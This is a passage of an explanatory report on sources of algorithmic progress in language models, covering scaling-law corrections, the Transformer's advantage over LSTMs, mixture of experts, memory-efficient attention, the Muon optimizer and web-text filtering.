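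Gundlach and colleagues then undid the changes to normalization, activation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once to build a "Retro" Transformer that resembles the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains from these four small changes predicts that the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33× because the gains overlap. This overlap explains nearly all of the gap between the predicted 21.7× and the measured 7.9× for the whole step from the older recurrent network to the modern Transformer. Dividing out the four changes leaves about 6× for the switch to the Transformer in both the prediction and the measurement.

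Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because the rest of it was built for a different engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's contribution. Similarly, two changes that both make training more stable may each look valuable when the other is missing.

However, it is uncertain how much the gains overlap. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training runs instead, the four changes together give 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

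### The widening gap to the LSTM

Before the Transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers. A Transformer can access each earlier token directly.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text. For each design they fitted

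L − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵃ

where 1.9 is the irreducible loss and the exponent a sets how quickly the rest shrinks.

| Design | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Retro Transformer's compute advantage over an LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the compute used for training. To match a Retro Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute C′ such that 39.7 × C′ to the power −0.067 equals 74.9 × C to the power −0.089, so the ratio C′/C grows as C to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a few seconds' work for one current chip, the LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute. It needs nearly 30 times as much at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and about 1,300 times as much at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the budget for 2023.

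The modern and Retro Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. If the small difference in exponents were real, the gain would roughly double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

### The 2020 rule for dividing compute

The second change whose savings grew with scale corrected a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Training compute C is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended very large models, relatively little text, and stopping well before the loss levelled off. Under its rule, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should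 make the model more than five times larger and use less than twice as much text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

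The reasoning behind the correction starts from the scaling law that Ho and colleagues later used, plus the irreducible loss E:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

With the compute fixed, a model 1% larger has to read about 1% less text. The size term, A/Nᵅ, then falls by α percent of itself, and the data term, B/Dᵝ, rises by β percent of itself. The best division is the point where these two changes cancel:

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

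Substituting D = C/(6N) gives N proportional to C^(β/(α + β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are 0.5 and the number of tokens per parameter stays constant at (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the familiar 20 tokens per parameter requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is 0.35.

The inefficiency of Kaplan's 2020 rule follows from the same formula. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With the best division of compute between model size and data, both terms shrink as C^−0.15. Under Kaplan's rule, the size term shrinks faster, as C^−0.25, but the data term shrinks only as C^−0.08. In a large run, the size term becomes negligible and the model has too little training text. The next table applies Gundlach and colleagues' conversion to four budgets.

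| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule: parameters, tokens | Best division: parameters, tokens | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.6 billion, 26 billion | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 41 billion, 40 billion | 5 billion, 320 billion | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18× |
| 10²⁶ | 34 trillion, 480 billion | 330 billion, 50 trillion | 130× |

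No developer followed the rule as far as the bottom rows. By the same formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data would have reached Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

### How the mistake arose

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had trained every model with the same schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, which made short runs look worse than they should. Later experiments point to other causes.

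Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then removed the suspected errors one by one. On web pages linked from Reddit, the exponent for model size started at 0.86, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73.

| Correction | Exponent after it |
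|---|---|
| None (reproduction) | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without any decay | 0.52 |

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count underestimates the compute of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Warm-up is the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues set its length at about 1.6 billion tokens, and some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run as the explanation, but this made little difference.

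Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the discrepancy to a related counting error. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters in the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. The table adds about 10 million parameters to a model with 10 million others, but only about 1% to a model with 10 billion. Leaving it out made small models look much smaller than they were and hardly changed large ones, so the best model size appeared to grow too fast with compute. When Pearce and Song trained five tiny models, the exponent relating the best size to compute was 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it.

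Later work still supports equal growth of parameters and tokens, but the constants are less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. Its refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data reduces the compute multiplier for Kaplan's rule from 3.7× to 2.4× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and from 130× to about 40× at 10²⁶. The formula itself may also need changing. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a modified law that mostly extrapolates better. In one test of far extrapolation, the original formula's error was six times as large, though in another the two were nearly equal.

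### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues put the pieces together for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Replacing an LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule gives a gain of 352×, and correcting the rule gives 3.7×. Changes whose gain is treated as constant give 2.6×, which is about the product of the measured 1.33× and the assumed 2× for mixture of experts.

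The first two factors are not fully independent. The Transformers in the experiments read 40 tokens per parameter, so they did not follow Kaplan's rule. The experiments therefore give only the combined factor of about 1,300, which Gundlach and colleagues divide by the calculated 3.7 to get an LSTM factor of 352. If the refitted constants are right and the correction was only a factor of 2.4, the LSTM factor rises to about 550 and the total stays the same.

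The paper gives the total as 3,360×, a factor of 6.5 short of 22,000×. Its November 2025 version gave 6,930×, and the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference still has that figure. Although the total fell by about half between versions, the share of the gain from changes whose benefit grows with scale barely moved, from close to 90% to 88% on a logarithmic scale. The paper suggests that better text, tokenizers, small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap to 22,000×. Its small-scale estimates of 3× for text and 1.6× for tokenizers would together fill most of that gap.

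In their reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of algorithmic gains to the switch to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues attributed about a fifth to it, a roughly sevenfold gain. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues' formula uses the same exponents for every design, so it cannot show one design's advantage over another growing with compute. They saw no clear slowdown after 2017 and took this as evidence that other innovations had followed, but a single switch whose value grows with compute would produce the same pattern. They did note that their figure could understate the Transformer's role if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

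### A Transformer as the baseline

The factor of 352 doesn't count toward progress since GPT-2, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. That leaves 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10×, for a baseline that follows Kaplan's rule.

GPT-2 came out a year before Kaplan's rule and did not follow it. It had 1.5 billion parameters and, by Karpathy's figure, trained on 100 billion tokens. That is close to the best split of its computing budget, which by the formula is 1.7 billion parameters and 86 billion tokens. Kaplan's rule would have given 7 billion parameters and about 20 billion tokens. (The formula assumes fresh text, but most of GPT-2's was repeated.) Correcting the rule therefore gained almost nothing relative to GPT-2, and the remaining gain is at most 2.6×, most of it the assumed 2× for mixture of experts. GPT-2 also already normalized before each block, the change that gave the largest single gain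 in the tests.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a slightly higher estimate, perhaps 10× from improvements to the model and its training since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the corrected rule. That estimate assumes 3× for mixture of experts and another 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. It works out to about 30% a year over the whole period, whereas benchmark studies report several-fold yearly gains for software as a whole.

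The choice of baseline affects the growth rate as well as the total. Take a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithms and differ only in size, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with ordinary Transformers trained with the same compute, each has the same assumed advantage of 2×, so algorithmic progress is 0% a year. Compared with LSTMs, the advantage grows by 63% a year if it scales with compute to the power 0.33 and compute grows about 4.4-fold a year (4.4 to the power 0.33 is 1.63). Compared with Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule, the advantage grows by about 70% a year between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

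A forecast can therefore be wrong even if its data are perfect. Someone who measures progress against a 2012 design could keep finding gains of 63% a year for as long as compute grows, even though developers who already use Transformers would get none of those gains.

This also changes how to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. Suppose compute grows from 10¹⁵ to 10²² FLOP while Transformers replace LSTMs. The extra compute is worth 7 powers of ten, and the switch is worth 0.8 at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 3.1 at 10²². Algorithms therefore get 3.1 of the 10.1 powers of ten, or 31%, if the switch comes last, but only 8% if it comes first. The Shapley division, which averages the two orders, gives them 19%.

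### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times that much computation. A small error in the exponents therefore produces a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, inside the tested range. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. This range includes the 22,000-fold estimate, but it is so wide that the rough agreement with that estimate is weak evidence for the reconstruction. In every version, the switch to the Transformer and the corrected rule supplied most of the gain. Changing the assumed irreducible loss had much less effect.

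The margins of error on the fitted exponents are at most 0.001, but they cover only the scatter of the points around the line, not the possibility that somebody could have trained the LSTMs better. Gundlach and colleagues did tune them with some care. They tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, using 5% of the full token budget each time, and confirmed that LSTMs with a second layer did worse. They also left out dropout, a standard technique of the time that randomly switches off parts of the network, after a test in which the loss was 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it.

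Even so, researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings can overturn an accepted result. For example, researchers long believed that plain gradient descent trained Transformers much worse than Adam, until newer work nearly closed the gap. It is also odd to extend a one-layer LSTM to 10²² FLOP, because anyone building a recurrent network that large would probably use more layers.

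*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM is competitive with Transformers, which suggests that the old LSTM fell behind because of its particular design rather than because it was recurrent. The historical comparison still holds, since the 2012 design is what people had. But if nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers with billions of dollars of chips would surely have improved the recurrent network, so the loss would have been less than 352-fold.

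The Transformer exponent of 0.093 is better supported, because it falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues measured in much larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives 0.154 on different text with a different tokenizer, so exponents may depend on the data as much as on the model's design. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and loss is a poor measure of improvements in data. Their models also processed passages of only 128 tokens, which are too short to show how much attention helps with long documents.

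The study covers innovations only through 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and recent work on mixture of experts. Some of that work finds that the advantage of mixture of experts also grows with scale. If so, the flat 2× is too low.

### Who gains if progress needs scale

Small developers gain much less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law would give. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, quoted Neil Thompson, a co-author of both studies, saying of the 2024 estimate that each year's efficiency gains let more users reach new levels of performance. That still holds, but the saving depends on the level. The compute saved in matching an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP was comparatively small, and the saving reached hundreds or thousands of times only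 in much larger runs.

Researchers with small budgets also struggle to find such improvements. At 10²⁰ FLOP, correcting Kaplan's rule was worth about 20%, which differences in tuning can easily hide. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers this as one reason the mistake lasted two years. The other is that finding it took hundreds of expensive runs.

The finding makes limits on compute look more useful to regulators. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If so, after five years a capped run could do what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so the treaty would also have to restrict research. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only a 2.6× improvement since 2017,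 or about 17% a year, to gains that are the same at every scale. If progress at fixed compute were limited to that rate, capped runs would improve by only a factor of about 2 in five years.

That comparison makes the cap look more effective than it would be, because the 17% leaves out better text, post-training and training on stronger models' outputs, all of which would continue under the cap. Forethought also draws the opposite conclusion about plans that let compute grow while holding back algorithms, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. Even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin today, so somebody would soon discover the architecture.

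The finding bears on whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and a fixed number of researchers requires returns to efficiency research above 1, and his central estimate is 1.07. The acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations, including 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and none of the fifth with the slowest. If part of the past progress came from growing compute, the rate at fixed compute is lower, and lowering that rate by less than a tenth would take the central estimate below 1. This effect is limited because he gives half the weight in his estimate of efficiency progress to the falling price of running models.

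In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader thought progress from software alone would fade because the other improvements were all small. Another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the gain (the share in an earlier version of the paper), nobody can know what a third would do. Forethought leaves the question open for a similar reason, since larger budgets may justify algorithms that nobody has had reason to try. Past progress offers little guidance because it includes only two such changes, and one of them corrected a mistake made only two years earlier.

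## What have newer model designs and optimizers added?

The period studied by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023. Since then, developers have adopted mixture of experts on a very large scale, attention that needs less memory, and a new optimizer, Muon. These changes save different resources, and only some of them reduce training compute.

### Mixture of experts

In a Transformer layer, attention collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small matrix that scores every expert for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 384 experts in each layer. Each token goes through six of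 them, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

Only active parameters count towards training compute, so DeepSeek has been able to increase total parameters faster than FLOP per token. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold, but FLOP per training token grew only 1.3-fold. The next table includes V4.1-Flash, a later model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Ratio | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
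|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve, and receive even more tokens, while the chips that hold the other experts sit idle. DeepSeek corrects this by adding a small bias to each expert's score. After every step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. Suppose the router gives a token a score of 0.500 for expert A and 0.490 for expert B, and A stays overloaded while B stays underused. After six steps, the adjusted scores are 0.494 and 0.496,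 so the token goes to B. The bias affects only the choice of expert, and the original score still weights the output.

Routing can also make a large run unstable. DeepSeek traced jumps in the loss to extreme values inside the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It limited some of the values in the experts to between −10 and 10. When the loss jumped, it returned to a slightly earlier point in training and, for a while, chose the experts using slightly older parameters than those used in the rest of the calculation. Choosing experts this way made training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek did it only after a jump. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why either measure works.

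Researchers have assumed that mixture of experts cuts training compute by a factor of 2 or 3, but the possible range is much wider. If parameters that are idle for most tokens contributed as much as those that are always active, V4-Pro would match an ordinary (dense) model of 1.6 trillion parameters and save a factor of 33. If they contributed nothing, it would match a dense model of only 49 billion parameters and save nothing. A saving of 2× or 3× would mean that idle parameters help, but much less than active ones.

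The saving from mixture-of-experts designs need not be the same for every model. The ratio of total to active parameters has nearly doubled in DeepSeek's models since 2024, and a saving measured at a low ratio may not hold at a high one. The saving may also grow with the size of the training run. It is smaller when measured in time than in FLOP, because tokens have to travel between chips.

Comparing released models doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek reports that the pre-trained version of V4.1-Flash is about as good as that of V4-Pro, which took 2.2 times as much compute to train. But both are mixtures of experts, and DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better text. V4.1-Flash also has a separate lookup table of 196 billion parameters, not counted in the 552 billion.

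### Attention that needs less memory

To produce a token, each attention layer computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The resulting scores weight an average of the earlier tokens' values. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the chip keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The cache therefore takes up

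bytes per token = layers × 2 × sets of keys and values × numbers per key × bytes per number

In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. Latent attention stores one short list of numbers per token and layer, and the heads' keys and values can be rebuilt from it. The first four rows of the table are for a hypothetical model with 40 layers, 64 heads, 128 numbers per key and BF16 storage. The last row is for V4.1-Flash, which also has 40 layers.

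| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head separate | 16,384 | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2,048 | 164 KB | 164 GB |
| Multi-query | 256 | 20 KB | 20 GB |
| Latent, 512 numbers | 512 | 41 KB | 41 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 640, in 4 layers only | 890 bytes | 0.9 GB |

V4.1-Flash's cache takes 890 bytes per token. Each entry has 512 numbers, which serve as both key and value for all heads. In a 4-bit format with an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, they take 288 bytes. Another 128 numbers, which the model uses to search the cache, take 68 bytes, for a total of 356 bytes per entry. Only four layers store entries, and the others reuse them or look only at the last 128 tokens. Three of the four merge every two tokens into one entry and the fourth keeps every token, so the model stores 2.5 entries per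 token, which take 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes. The cache for the last 128 tokens is additional, but it does not grow with the length of the text.

DeepSeek says this is 437 times less than its first model needed. It describes the loss of quality from 4-bit storage as marginal.

The gain appears when people use the model. With grouped-query attention, the cache for a million tokens would take up 164 GB, too much for an 80 GB chip, and reading it at 2 terabytes a second would take 82 milliseconds for every new token. V4.1-Flash uses the short entries to search its cache and reads only the 512 best matches in each layer. Lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per new token by only a quarter. Most layers in the second half of the network also don't process the user's text in full, which nearly halves the computation needed to read a long prompt.

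In training, the chips process a whole passage at once and discard the keys and values after each step, so there is no cache to shrink. The number of active parameters hardly changes, so 6ND hardly changes either. But 6ND leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which makes up most of the total on very long passages. Attention methods that need less computation make it practical to train on such passages. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on passages of 64,000 tokens from the start and switched to passages of a million tokens after 34 trillion tokens of training.

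*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) catalogues 59 releases from 14 model families and finds that attention designs are still diversifying. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, still look up individual earlier tokens instead of relying only on a running summary. Tan, Shen and colleagues caution that their catalogue shows which designs developers adopted, not which ones made their models good.

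### Muon

The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that gradient, so every parameter moves by a similar amount. AdamW treats each number in a weight matrix separately, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole.

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has the averaged gradient

[10 9; 9 10]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If both inputs rise together, this matrix multiplies them by 19. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them by only 1. If the gradients are steady, AdamW moves all four weights by the same amount, [1 1; 1 1], which changes how the layer responds to the sum of its inputs and leaves its response to their difference untouched. Muon's update is [1 0; 0 1], which changes both responses equally.

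In general, any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ holds the singular values, the amounts by which M stretches each direction. They are 19 and 1 in the example. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. Computing the singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and repeats

M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

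Each repetition turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. For the first eight repetitions, DeepSeek sets a, b and c to 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315, so a value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, then 0.118, then 0.40. For the last two, it uses 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring values already near 1 even closer to it. With these constants, 0.5 becomes 0.83 and then 0.999.

The main claim for Muon is that it halves the compute needed for training. In *Muon* (2025), which tested models with latent attention and mixture of experts, the optimizer reached any given loss with 48 to 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed. The losses in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) agree with this. With the Chinchilla amount of text, AdamW reached a loss of 2.943 and Muon 2.895. With eight times as much text, they reached 2.801 and 2.738. The extra text lowered AdamW's loss by 0.142,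 or 0.047 per doubling, so Muon's lead of 0.048 at the smaller budget matched the gain from about one doubling of text.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports less favourable results for Muon on four small models, two for language and two for images. Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW won on language when the two were compared by training time on a single chip, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the run. Muon was also harder to tune. With settings picked at random from a fixed list, its results fell an average of 13.7% short of the best, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

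Muon's time penalty should almost disappear in large runs. One repetition of its formula takes about 6m²n operations for a matrix with sides m and n, where m is the shorter side. Computing the gradient takes 6mn operations per token. Muon therefore adds km/T times the gradient's work, where k is the number of repetitions and T is the number of tokens that reach the matrix in each step. With m = 1,000, five repetitions and 16,000 tokens, it adds 31%. V4-Pro's experts have m = 3,072, and an average expert receives about 1.5 million of the 94 million tokens in each step, so ten repetitions add about 2%.

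DeepSeek trained all of its V4 models with Muon, except for the embedding tables and a few other parts, which used AdamW or another method. Muon also lowers training memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 12, because it needs no running average of the squared gradient. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek applied Muon to the query and key weights of each attention head separately, which worked better than one update for all heads. DeepSeek says the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi-K3, two other large open models, found the same.

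A lower pre-training loss may not carry over to the finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models with Muon and AdamW, then trained them further on mathematical questions and answers. After 2.4 billion tokens of pre-training, the Muon model learned more from the further training and forgot less. With much more pre-training text, the AdamW model did better, even though its pre-training loss was still higher. The reversal came sooner in larger models, which is a bad sign for Muon. But a 60-million-parameter model is tiny, and checking the result at V4-Pro's scale would mean paying for a second run with AdamW.

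### New connections between layers

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual, which the next layer takes as its input. Hyper-connections keep several totals (four in DeepSeek's models) and mix them between layers with learned weights. If the mixing amplified the numbers by 10% each time, 61 layers would multiply them by more than 300. DeepSeek found that training with hyper-connections often became unstable in models with many layers.

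Its version, mHC, requires the mixing weights to be positive and each row and column to add up to 1. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, totals of 3 and 5 become 3.5 and 4.5, which still add up to 8. After much optimization, mHC makes a training stage take 6.7% longer.

Attention residuals, from the developers of the Kimi models, replace the running total with a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) tested both ideas and a design of its own on a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested attention residuals on smaller models, and the table shows their results for the smallest.

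| Design | Loss, 10 billion parameters | Loss, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 1.898 | 2.058 |
| mHC | 1.871 | – |
| Attention residuals | 1.867 | 2.042 |
| Both together | 1.861 | – |
| Multi-stream attention residuals | 1.847 | – |

The gains overlap, as in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. mHC and attention residuals lowered the loss by 0.027 and 0.031 separately, but by only 0.037 together. The gain from attention residuals was only about half as large in Xiong and colleagues' test, although the two tests used different models and text.

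### Gains that vanish when the model can grow

Karypis and colleagues' test of learned position frequencies shows how to measure a compute multiplier fairly. They trained models of five sizes, each on 20 tokens per parameter. For models below 1.3 billion parameters, they tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

At 217 million parameters, the standard design reached a loss of 2.9035 and the altered one 2.8978. The next standard model, with 608 million parameters, took 9.5 times the compute and reached 2.6304. If the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute between these two points, the standard design needs 9.5 to the power 0.0057/0.273, or 1.048 times the compute, to match the altered one. Karypis and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve with an irreducible loss to all five sizes, which changed the multipliers by less than 0.01.

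Xiong and colleagues' own invention, attention latent feedback, shows what can go wrong when the model size is fixed. It lets each layer read what deeper layers computed for the previous token. Training then requires a second pass through the model during the last quarter of the run, which multiplies total compute by 1.253. On their 1.6-billion-parameter model, the method lowered the loss from 2.0577 to 2.0333. An ordinary model of the same size needed 1.38 times as much text to match that. Dividing 1.38 by 1.253 gives a compute multiplier of 1.10, so the method appears to save compute.

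But someone with extra compute would normally enlarge the model too, because in the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, more text shrinks only the data term and leaves the size term unchanged. Xiong and colleagues also trained an ordinary 2.6-billion-parameter model on more text, using 2.8 times the compute, and it reached a loss of 1.9400. By the same interpolation, an ordinary model with 1.253 times the compute would reach about 2.032, slightly better than latent feedback. Repeating the calculation from 2.6 to 4 billion parameters gives a multiplier of almost exactly 1. Xiong and colleagues agree that a larger ordinary model uses training compute about as efficiently as latent feedback.

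Latent feedback can still be worth using because it adds only 1.1% to the compute needed for each answer. An ordinary model with 25% more training compute would have about 12% more active parameters, so each answer would take about 12% more compute. Latent feedback also helps a developer who has run out of training text.

The same problem affects Muon's 2× gain, because the comparisons behind it hold the model size fixed. On Karypis and colleagues' ladder, where size and text grow together, Muon's lead of 0.048 would be worth about 1.5×. This is a rough conversion between different sets of text, but the gain is probably below 2×. Attention residuals gain about 1.15× on Xiong and colleagues' ladder, before counting the compute needed to run them.

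### Which cost each change lowers

| Change | Training compute for a given loss | Large runs | Cost of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | perhaps 2–3× less | needs load balancing and protection from loss spikes | fewer active parameters |
| Muon | about 1.5–2× less | a quarter less memory | no change |
| Grouped-query and latent attention | little change | little change | 8 to 32 times less cache in the example |
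| Sparse, compressed attention | little change on short passages | makes very long passages affordable | nearly flat cost as the text gets longer |
| mHC | somewhat less | keeps hyper-connections stable | slightly more work per token |
| Latent feedback | no change once size can grow | a second pass late in training | a better model for 1.1% more compute |

Only the gains in the first column count toward the model multiplier. Multiplying the gains from mixture of experts, Muon and attention residuals gives 3.5× to 7×, or less if they overlap. Spread over the four years since 2022, that is at most about 40 to 60% a year, well short of the several-fold gains in benchmark studies. Some of the most elaborate engineering in DeepSeek's reports went into the other two columns, which let users work with longer documents and pay lower prices.

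Even these figures are probably too high. Laboratories usually test their own changes against baselines they tuned themselves, and they mostly publish what went into the final model. The paper comparing residual designs ranked its own first. Papers mention failures only in passing. DeepSeek, for example, notes that ordinary hyper-connections were unstable, and that it dropped a component from V4.1-Flash's lookup table because the gain did not justify the complexity. If a laboratory tries twenty small changes and publishes the best, part of the published gain is luck. On the other hand, closed laboratories publish much less about their designs, so the table leaves out whatever they have found.

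## How does filtering web text make a model better?

Better designs and optimizers lower the compute a model needs to learn from a given text, but developers can also choose better text. By the 6ND formula, training on a token of spam takes as many operations as training on a token from a physics textbook, so removing spam frees those operations for text that teaches the model more. Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a web archive that Radford and colleagues avoided because of its poor quality. Developers now use it but discard nearly all of it.

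### From crawl to training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each step.

| Step | Documents left (billion) | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Extract text from 104 crawls | 252.6 | 100% |
| Apply rules, keep only English | 38.8 | 15.4% |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| Remove near copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
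| Cut repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| Choose by topic and quality | 3.15 | 1.2% |

A crawled page is HTML full of menus, advertisements and footers, so the first step is to extract the main text. The choice of extraction program affects the finished model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the same pages extracted in three ways. Common Crawl's ready-made text led to a score of 20.7 on the CORE tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Two stricter programs led to 24.1 and 24.5.

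Simple rules then drop pages from blocked addresses, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. A small classifier guesses each page's language from short sequences of characters. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, also removed single lines such as "3 likes", and discarded the whole page if this cut more than 5% of it. In their pipeline, 48% of documents remained after language identification and 23% after the other rules. Such rules make mistakes; for example, Penedo and colleagues found that lists of banned words can easily block medical and legal pages.

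Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each document to a short code, called a hash, and look for repeated codes. For near copies, most pipelines use MinHash. The program cuts each document into short overlapping pieces, hashes every piece and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this with many hash functions. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals the share of pieces they have in common, so if 90 of 100 values match, the documents are about 90% alike. Finally, the Olmo developers looked for passages of 500 bytes or more that occur in several places and kept at least one copy of each. That step hardly changed the number of documents but removed 14% of the text.

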